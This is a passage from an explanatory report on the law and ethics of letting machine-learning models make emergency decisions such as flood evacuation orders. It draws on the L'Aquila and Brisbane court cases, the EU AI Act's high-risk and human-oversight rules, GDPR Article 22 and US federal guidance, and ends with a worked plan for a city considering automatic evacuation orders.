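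The judges also gave weight to the agreement among four experienced engineers. This agreement would be stronger evidence if they hadn't discussed the same model runs under the same senior engineer.

The victims also lost partly because of how they had argued their case. They had prepared for the ordinary standard, so no witness had said what other dam operators would consider completely unreasonable. Future plaintiffs who present such evidence might do better against a public authority.

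### Four tests for a decision based on a forecast

Italian prosecutors brought criminal charges against individuals, while the Australian victims sued the engineers' employers for damages, so the two cases can't be combined into one rule. But the judges in both had to consider similar questions about knowledge, duty, competent practice and causation.

The Australian judges assessed the engineers on what they knew or ought to have known at the time. The judges relied mainly on emails, reports and saved model runs, since the engineers remembered little of what they had thought. They also tried to exclude hindsight. On 7 January, and for most of 9 January, it wasn't clear that Brisbane would flood.

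All parties agreed that the engineers had to follow the manual. But the appeal judges held that breaching it isn't automatically negligent, and that engineers could rely on any reasonable reading of a document written for engineers. As far as reports show, De Bernardinis was convicted for what he told the public, not for breaching a written procedure.

The trial judge judged the engineers by what a reasonably competent engineer would have done. The appeal court held that Seqwater was liable only if no comparable authority could have defended its engineers' conduct.

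In both cases, people had to show that the act caused their particular loss. Parts of Brisbane would have flooded even if the dam had released nothing, so each owner had to show that better releases would have kept the water out of their building. Relatives in L'Aquila similarly had to connect a particular death with the reassurance.

### Following or overriding a learned model

Neither case involved a machine-learning model, so applying these tests to one is an inference rather than settled law. Courts in other countries may use other standards, and statutes on AI may add duties.

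Suppose a public authority's machine-learning model gives a 5% chance of a flood tonight. The manual sets the threshold for a warning at 20%, so the official on duty doesn't warn anyone, and the river floods. Engineers later discover that the model was badly wrong because its training data contained no rain that heavy.

The official who followed the model has a good defence if no other evidence pointed to a flood. But if the model's documentation warned about extreme rain, or a gauge upstream was rising fast, a court could find that the official should not have relied on the model. Following the manual would help the defence, though less if the manual also required the official to check the gauges. The victims would have to prove that a warning would have reached them in time and that they would have acted on it.

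"I followed the model" is probably a weaker excuse than Malone's, because he followed an experienced colleague who was in charge and whom he could question. A model has no such authority unless the manual gives it some, and even then the people who approved the manual would have to explain why they trusted the model for floods of that size.

If an official overrides the same model, sends a warning and turns out to be right, that doesn't excuse a badly chosen instruction in the warning. If the official tells people to drive along a road that is about to flood, a court would consider whether that instruction was reasonable, regardless of the model's error. An official who adds "there is no danger" to a 5% forecast would also be answerable for those words, as De Bernardinis was, even if the model's developers had stated the uncertainty correctly.

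Officials may worry more about overriding a model that turns out to be right than about following one that turns out to be wrong. In Brisbane, the victims needed an expert to build ten simulations and spend 22 days in the witness box to show what better engineers would have done. When an official overrides a model, its saved output already shows the alternative and when it was available. Officials who follow a wrong model leave no such record of a better decision, so they may find it safer to follow the model even when they have good reason to doubt it.

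A written procedure for departing from the model would reduce that pressure. Wivenhoe's manual had a procedure for departing from its own rules. The senior engineer first had to try to reach Seqwater's chairperson and the head of a state department. The engineers considered using this procedure in January 2011 but did not.

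## Legal and ethical conditions for delegating emergency decisions

The judges in the L'Aquila and Brisbane cases assessed decisions years after people had made them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead sets conditions that high-risk AI systems must meet before anyone uses them. These systems include software that sorts emergency calls. A model used to issue evacuation orders for a whole city probably doesn't count as high-risk, although its mistakes could harm far more people at once.

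Other rules only partly fill this gap. EU data-protection law restricts automated decisions about individuals, and a US memorandum covers federal agencies. The UN and the EU's scientific advisers have made non-binding recommendations.

### Which emergency systems are high-risk

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and permits high-risk uses under strict conditions. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses. Its point 5(d), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients.

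The official reason, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that these systems make decisions in situations critical to people's lives, health and property. The people affected also have little chance to protect themselves. A caller whom the software ranks too low doesn't know the ranking exists and may die before anyone can correct it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to point 5(d). The European Commission has also published examples, including these:

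| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Sorts calls to 112, the European emergency number, and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Transcribes a panicked caller and picks out keywords, without classifying the call | Not listed |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and automatically sends crews | High-risk |
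| Suggests where to place crews before a likely flood, for a commander to confirm | Listed, but exempt |
| Forecasts floods or monitors weather and earthquakes, with no link to dispatch | Not listed |

Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest software closely resembles the second example, so it would be high-risk even though a person still decided what to send. That classification is sensible because a prompt on the screen can change the person's decision.

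The exemption in the fifth example comes from Article 6(3), which removes some systems from the high-risk class if they only do preparatory work or a narrow procedural task. The exemption is harder to defend if the commander approves every suggestion without checking it, because the tool's output then determines where the crews go, even though the tool is still legally described as preparatory.

These classifications may still change because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* is a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026. Even final guidelines would only interpret the law, and a court could read it differently.

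### Are flood, storm and earthquake warnings covered?

In the Commission's examples, flood and storm forecasting and earthquake monitoring fall outside point 5(d) unless they are linked to dispatching emergency services. The examples don't mention evacuation orders. On a literal reading, point 5(d) doesn't cover a system that only orders residents to evacuate, because the order doesn't dispatch emergency services. If the system also sends police to clear the streets, it is very probably covered, because a link to dispatch is also what makes the wildfire example high-risk.

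A city could avoid the high-risk rules by having an official dispatch the crews while the model alone ordered the evacuation of 20,000 people. That would be inconsistent with a law meant to regulate systems according to their risk. The European Commission must assess every year whether Annex III needs changing, and it could use that review to propose adding evacuation orders.

Some warning systems may instead fall under point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives as high-risk examples a system that links live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic during floods, and one that predicts sewage overflows that would affect drinking water.

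By the same reasoning, a learned model that closed a road tunnel before a flood or shut off a city's gas after an earthquake would probably be high-risk. A model that only warned drivers that the tunnel may flood probably wouldn't be, because it wouldn't operate any infrastructure. A 2026 amendment also ties the term "safety component" more closely to what the provider intends the system to do. The provider is the developer or company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name.

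All of this applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions or decisions. A program that follows rules written entirely by people probably doesn't qualify, so a siren that sounds when a river passes 4 metres would fall outside the Act, while the same siren triggered by a learned model might be covered, even though a false alarm from either would affect residents in much the same way. It is unclear whether complex simulation models qualify.

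### What human oversight means in Article 14

High-risk systems have to allow effective oversight by people while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to enable the people in charge to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
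- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

It is unusual for a law to name a psychological tendency such as automation bias, but making operators aware of the bias is a weak remedy. A dispatcher who knows about it may still have only ten seconds to judge a prediction. A daily warning about over-reliance might satisfy an inspector without changing any decisions. A better test of compliance would be to give operators some wrong outputs in an exercise and count how many they reject.

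Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (SAPEA, December 2025), a report from the EU's scientific advisers, says that the article explicitly prohibits high-risk systems that operate without routine human oversight, and that this rules out fully autonomous decisions even when time is short. That reading goes further than the wording of the law. Letting a system act under supervision seems compatible with Article 14, provided that the supervisor can intervene in practice.

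Alerts that go out within seconds are harder to oversee. Nobody can stop an earthquake alert once the software triggers it, but an engineer can switch off a faulty system before it sends another. Courts haven't settled whether that would be enough oversight for a high-risk system.

The Act requires two people to confirm a result when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, but it has no such rule for emergency alerts or dispatch. Hawaii's requirement that two officers validate every alert is therefore stricter than what Article 14 requires for alerts.

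### What the emergency service itself must do

The 2024 text of Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep, for at least six months, any of the system's automatic logs that they control.

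In an emergency, the person overseeing a model most needs the authority to override it. A trained night officer who must wake a director before overriding the model can't oversee it effectively while the director is asleep. The officer also needs support, since someone answering phones can't watch a model at the same time.

The EU has weakened a more general training duty. Providers and deployers of AI originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they need only take measures to support that understanding. For high-risk systems, a service still has to show that its overseers are competent, which is harder than showing that they attended a course.

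Before deploying a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights (SpringLex, *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, 2024). The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them and how they can complain. For a dispatch system, it should show whether the software understands callers with strong accents. Critical infrastructure is exempt, so a city wouldn't need this assessment for a model that closes tunnels.

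### Using a system before its checks are complete

High-risk systems normally go through a conformity assessment before use to check that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 46 allows a national authority to authorise a system for a limited period while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health.

The European Commission's *Recital 130* says that civil protection authorities may put a specific high-risk system into service in duly justified situations. Under the 2024 text of Article 46, they can start without authorisation if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, but they must request authorisation during or after use without undue delay. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard its outputs.

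The exception is useful if, for example, a dam is about to fail and a university has an uncertified flood model. It allows the model to be used without a conformity assessment, but someone must still be in charge. Under the refusal rule, a city can delete the model's maps, but it can't undo an evacuation that has already happened.

A service that expects floods every autumn would struggle to call each one exceptional. It has months between floods to get the model assessed, and it shouldn't rely on the exception instead.

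### The dates after July 2026

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028.

If a system is already in use when the duties start, they apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that introduced a high-risk dispatch system in November 2027 and made no significant design changes could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before having to comply.

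The European Union attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors. This is a fair reason, since a provider can't easily prove compliance without a standard. But emergency services buy software for many years, so a service that signs a contract in 2026 should require the 2027 conditions in it. Otherwise it may later have to pay to add a log or an override that the system wasn't designed to have.

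### When software decides about one person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that the agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender formally decides on the loan.

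The ruling suggests that an emergency system may still fall under Article 22 even if a person always clicks "approve". If a company used health records to rank households for rescue, and the fire service followed the ranking in 98% of cases, a court might treat the ranking as the decision. This is an inference, because the case concerned credit and courts would have to decide how heavily rescuers must rely on a score before it counts as a decision.

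Article 22 is unlikely to apply to an evacuation order for a whole district if the model uses only rain and river levels, because it doesn't process anyone's personal data. The order may still affect people more than a refused loan would. Data-protection law therefore covers decisions about whom to rescue first better than decisions to evacuate a district.

The GDPR also allows organisations to use personal data to protect someone's vital interests, and SAPEA notes that one of the regulation's recitals mentions epidemics and disasters. But this provision only gives responders a lawful basis for using the data. If software alone decides who gets a rescue boat, the city still needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

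### The US memorandum and international advice

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The uses it presumes to be high-impact include safety-critical functions of dams and emergency services. Federal agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal it where appropriate.

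Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum covers federal bodies such as the US Geological Survey. It doesn't bind states, counties or cities, which issue most evacuation orders, or companies that alert phone users directly. A new administration can also replace it without a vote in Congress, as happened to the previous memorandum after about a year.

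UNDRR asks countries to name national focal points for AI in warning systems, set up clear accountability frameworks, and keep human oversight of life-safety decisions. The advice is not binding, and it leaves open whether oversight means approving each message or setting the warning threshold in advance, which is the main question for a fast-moving hazard.

Mauritius has chosen to require human approval. At a panel in February 2026, its technology minister, Avinash Ramtohul, said that messages in a planned cell-broadcast system should be "human verified" and that this was part of the country's policy. Digital Watch's *National Disaster Management Authority* (2026) gives a transcript. Ramtohul was worried about hackers as well as bad predictions, since a tampered message could alarm the whole country. His statement describes a policy, not a statute that a court could enforce.

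Ramtohul said that flash floods in Mauritius can develop within a couple of hours. That leaves time for a two-minute check if someone is on duty, but if verification means finding a minister at night, it could take up most of the warning time.

SAPEA's report to the European Commission is advisory and not binding. It advises against using AI for morally difficult trade-offs, for crises unlike any in the training data, and for situations where local knowledge matters but is missing from the data. It also found that many crisis tools, including evacuation-planning algorithms, don't yet fully meet the AI Act's standards for high-risk systems. Their makers often lack proper documentation, and few services have tested human oversight under stress.

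There is also no evidence yet on how much human control suits each task in crisis management, according to SAPEA. It is therefore hard to justify a rule that always requires a person or one that always lets the machine act.

### Who is responsible when nobody had control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People usually hold someone responsible only if that person could foresee and control what happened. The developers of a learning system can't fully predict what it will do, and an operator may be unable to control it. If the system causes harm, perhaps nobody meets those conditions.

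One reply is that people chose to install the system, set its threshold and accept its known error rate. They can answer for those choices even if nobody foresaw the particular mistake. This reply is more convincing when tests had already revealed the weakness than when the developers tested carefully and the system failed in a way that no expert had considered.

Responsibility includes more than blame. A city can promise to explain a failure, correct it and pay the people it harmed without proving that anyone was careless. Even if nobody is blamed, which may be right if nobody did anything wrong, an injured resident still has someone to contact.

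The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described almost the opposite problem, the "moral crumple zone", in which an operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Emergency services could easily create a post whose holder can veto a model's decisions but has no realistic chance to check them. Suppose a model issues 12 evacuation orders during a storm, and one officer has ten minutes to veto any of them, or 50 seconds for each. If an order turns out to be wrong, the record will show that a named person had the power to stop it, but will show less clearly that the person had too little time to check it.

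Dismissing that officer would also remove pressure to improve the model. A fair rule would make operators responsible only for decisions they had the time, information and authority to make, and the organisation responsible for the rest.

### Control without approving every decision

Many writers on automated weapons and vehicles call for meaningful human control. In an influential 2018 account, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The second is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and their own responsibility for it.

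Requiring a person to press a button doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. An officer who approves every order without understanding the model fails the tracing condition. An automatic earthquake alert could meet both conditions if its threshold reflects how little disruption taking cover causes, and if named engineers understand the settings and are accountable for them.

A flood model may fail the tracking condition even when its forecast is perfect. Suppose it triggers an order to evacuate a hospital at night, when moving patients on ventilators is more dangerous than keeping them upstairs. That danger is a good reason to stay, but the model has no input for it. Its designers must either add that information or exclude the hospital from automatic orders.

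SAPEA recommends setting such limits in advance. A system should operate only where it is technically able to and where people have decided that it ought to. For example, software might be able to calculate which of two districts to flood to save the other, but residents can reasonably expect elected officials to make and defend that choice.

### Unequal errors

A model usually makes more mistakes where it has less data. Google's flood forecasts, for instance, scored much better in some regions than in others. Accuracy can also vary within one city if a wealthy district has river gauges and an informal settlement has none.

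Suppose each district has had ten floods, and the city uses the same threshold for both. These figures are invented:

| | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with gauges | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| District without gauges | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| District without gauges, lower threshold | 9 | 1 | 40 |

The city can report that it catches 75% of floods overall, but that figure hides the difference between the two districts. If the city lowers the warning threshold in the district without gauges, it catches as many floods there as in the other district, but residents have to evacuate needlessly four times as often. They may also have smaller savings and less secure jobs, so each needless evacuation would cost them more.

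No choice of threshold can make both kinds of error equal across the two districts, but better measurements could. This is a strong argument for buying gauges before automation, or at least for telling residents in which districts the model performs poorly. Not using the model anywhere would also treat the districts equally, but people in both would lose its warnings.

### The case that delay also kills

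The best argument for automation is that requiring approval is also a decision that can kill people. If people drown while an official considers a correct warning, the approval rule contributed to their deaths. Those deaths are easier to overlook than the harm from a false order because there is no faulty message to point to. In Valencia, the technical validation took under three minutes, but the discussion about the alert took hours.

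A preset trigger can also be more democratic than a decision made at night, because elected officials can set it in public after hearing from doctors and residents. This answers much of SAPEA's objection to letting machines make moral trade-offs, provided the officials made the trade-off themselves and didn't just accept the vendor's default.

The cost of waiting can be compared with the benefit of a check. Let p be the share of the model's alarms that are true, and let C and L be the cost and the avoidable loss from the cost-loss rule. Suppose a person's check would stop a share q of the false alarms, but the delay would lose a share s of the avoidable loss in a real flood. Per alarm, the delay costs psL on average and the check saves (1 − p)qC. Automatic action is better when:

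psL > (1 − p)qC

This example uses the earlier figures of 1 million for C and 20 million for L, and assumes that 30% of alarms are true and that a person would stop 80% of the false ones. If waiting for that person's check loses a share s of what the evacuation could save, the delay costs an average of 6 million × s per alarm. The check saves an average of 0.56 million per alarm, so automatic action is better if s is more than about 9%.

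If the person would also wrongly stop 5% of the true alarms, that figure falls to about 5%. A tired official who can't see the river might do worse. But when a flood is six hours away, a ten-minute check may do almost no harm and prevent several needless evacuations. The argument supports automatic orders much more for fast floods than for slow ones.

It also assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. If 30 cities buy the same software and an update contains a bug, all 30 might evacuate on the same afternoon and have no spare buses or shelters to share. Having a person in each city check the alarm would be a useful safeguard against that, even if this check were too slow for an ordinary alarm.

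### A city that wants automatic evacuation orders

Suppose a European city wants a machine-learning model to order evacuations by cell broadcast, without an official approving each order. The orders would cover a riverside district of 20,000 people, where floods arrive about two hours after heavy rain. The table shows whether each condition is law, guidance or an ethical argument. In the table, "if high-risk" refers to the duties that start in December 2027.

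| What to settle | Status |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Law |
| Tested error rates | Law if high-risk, otherwise guidance |
| Thresholds | Ethical argument |
| Stop mechanism | Law if high-risk, otherwise ethical argument |
| Logs | Law if high-risk; keeping them for years is an ethical argument |
| Retraction | Law if high-risk, as far as staff must be able to reverse an output; the prepared message is an ethical argument |
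| Compensation | Law for harm the city is liable for; payment without fault is an ethical argument |
| Review | Law if high-risk or if software alone decides about individuals, otherwise guidance |

The city should first check its legal authority, which even a perfect model would not expand. National or regional law determines who may order people to leave. If it names a minister or mayor, the city's lawyers must find out whether that person can sign a standing order that takes effect at a preset trigger. If not, the system could still automatically advise people to leave, while the official decides whether to make leaving compulsory.

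The lawyers should also settle whether the system is high-risk, which it very probably is if it sends crews as well as messages. If it only sends messages, the city could still choose to follow the rules for high-risk systems, since the danger to residents is no smaller.

Testing will be difficult because floods are rare. If the district has had four floods since records began, a model that catches only 47% of floods would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. The city therefore needs tests on other rivers and on simulated floods, including some with missing or false gauge readings.

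The city should also run the model without carrying out its orders before giving it control. One year without a false order isn't enough, because a model that averages three a year would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. After three such years, the city could be fairly confident that the rate was below one a year. SAPEA recommends testing before deployment and deliberately trying to make the system fail, which would reveal informative failures sooner.

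The elected council should set the probability threshold for evacuation orders. No law specifies a number. If the council chooses a low threshold, such as 10%, residents should know before the first order to expect false alarms. Otherwise, they will take a false alarm as proof that the model is broken. The council might choose a higher threshold for care homes, where moving people is more dangerous.

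**A stop button** must transfer the model's job to a named person who is awake, has the gauge readings and can send an order, because a warning system, unlike a machine tool, is dangerous to switch off when a flood is coming. The city should also give that person a few minutes to veto each of the model's orders, since two hours' notice leaves time for this, and let the order go out if nobody answers.

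The logs should record the gauge readings, forecast, model version, threshold and every attempt to intervene. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much too short, since the first judgment on the Brisbane flood came almost nine years after the event. A city that deletes its logs after six months may avoid embarrassment, but its duty officer will have no evidence of what the screen showed.

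The city shouldn't delegate the decision to retract an evacuation order, even if it delegates the decision to issue one. In the earlier example, a needless evacuation costs 1 million, while sending people home into a real flood could cause losses of 20 million. There is also more time to check a retraction, because people who have already left can wait half an hour. The city should write the retraction message beforehand and include where people should stay if only part of the district is safe.

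**Compensation** depends first on national liability law, and the Brisbane appeal showed that a public authority may owe nothing for an ordinary mistake. The city could still set up a fund that pays without anyone proving fault. Paying each of the 20,000 residents €60 after a needless order would cost €1.2 million, or €400,000 a year if there were one such order every three years. The payments would also make the council bear some of the losses it imposes on residents when it chooses a low threshold.

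The city should review every order and every missed flood, and publish the results by neighbourhood. Someone outside its emergency department should lead the reviews, because the department chose the system. The council should also set an end date for the delegation, perhaps after two flood seasons, so that it lapses unless councillors consider the error figures and vote to renew it.
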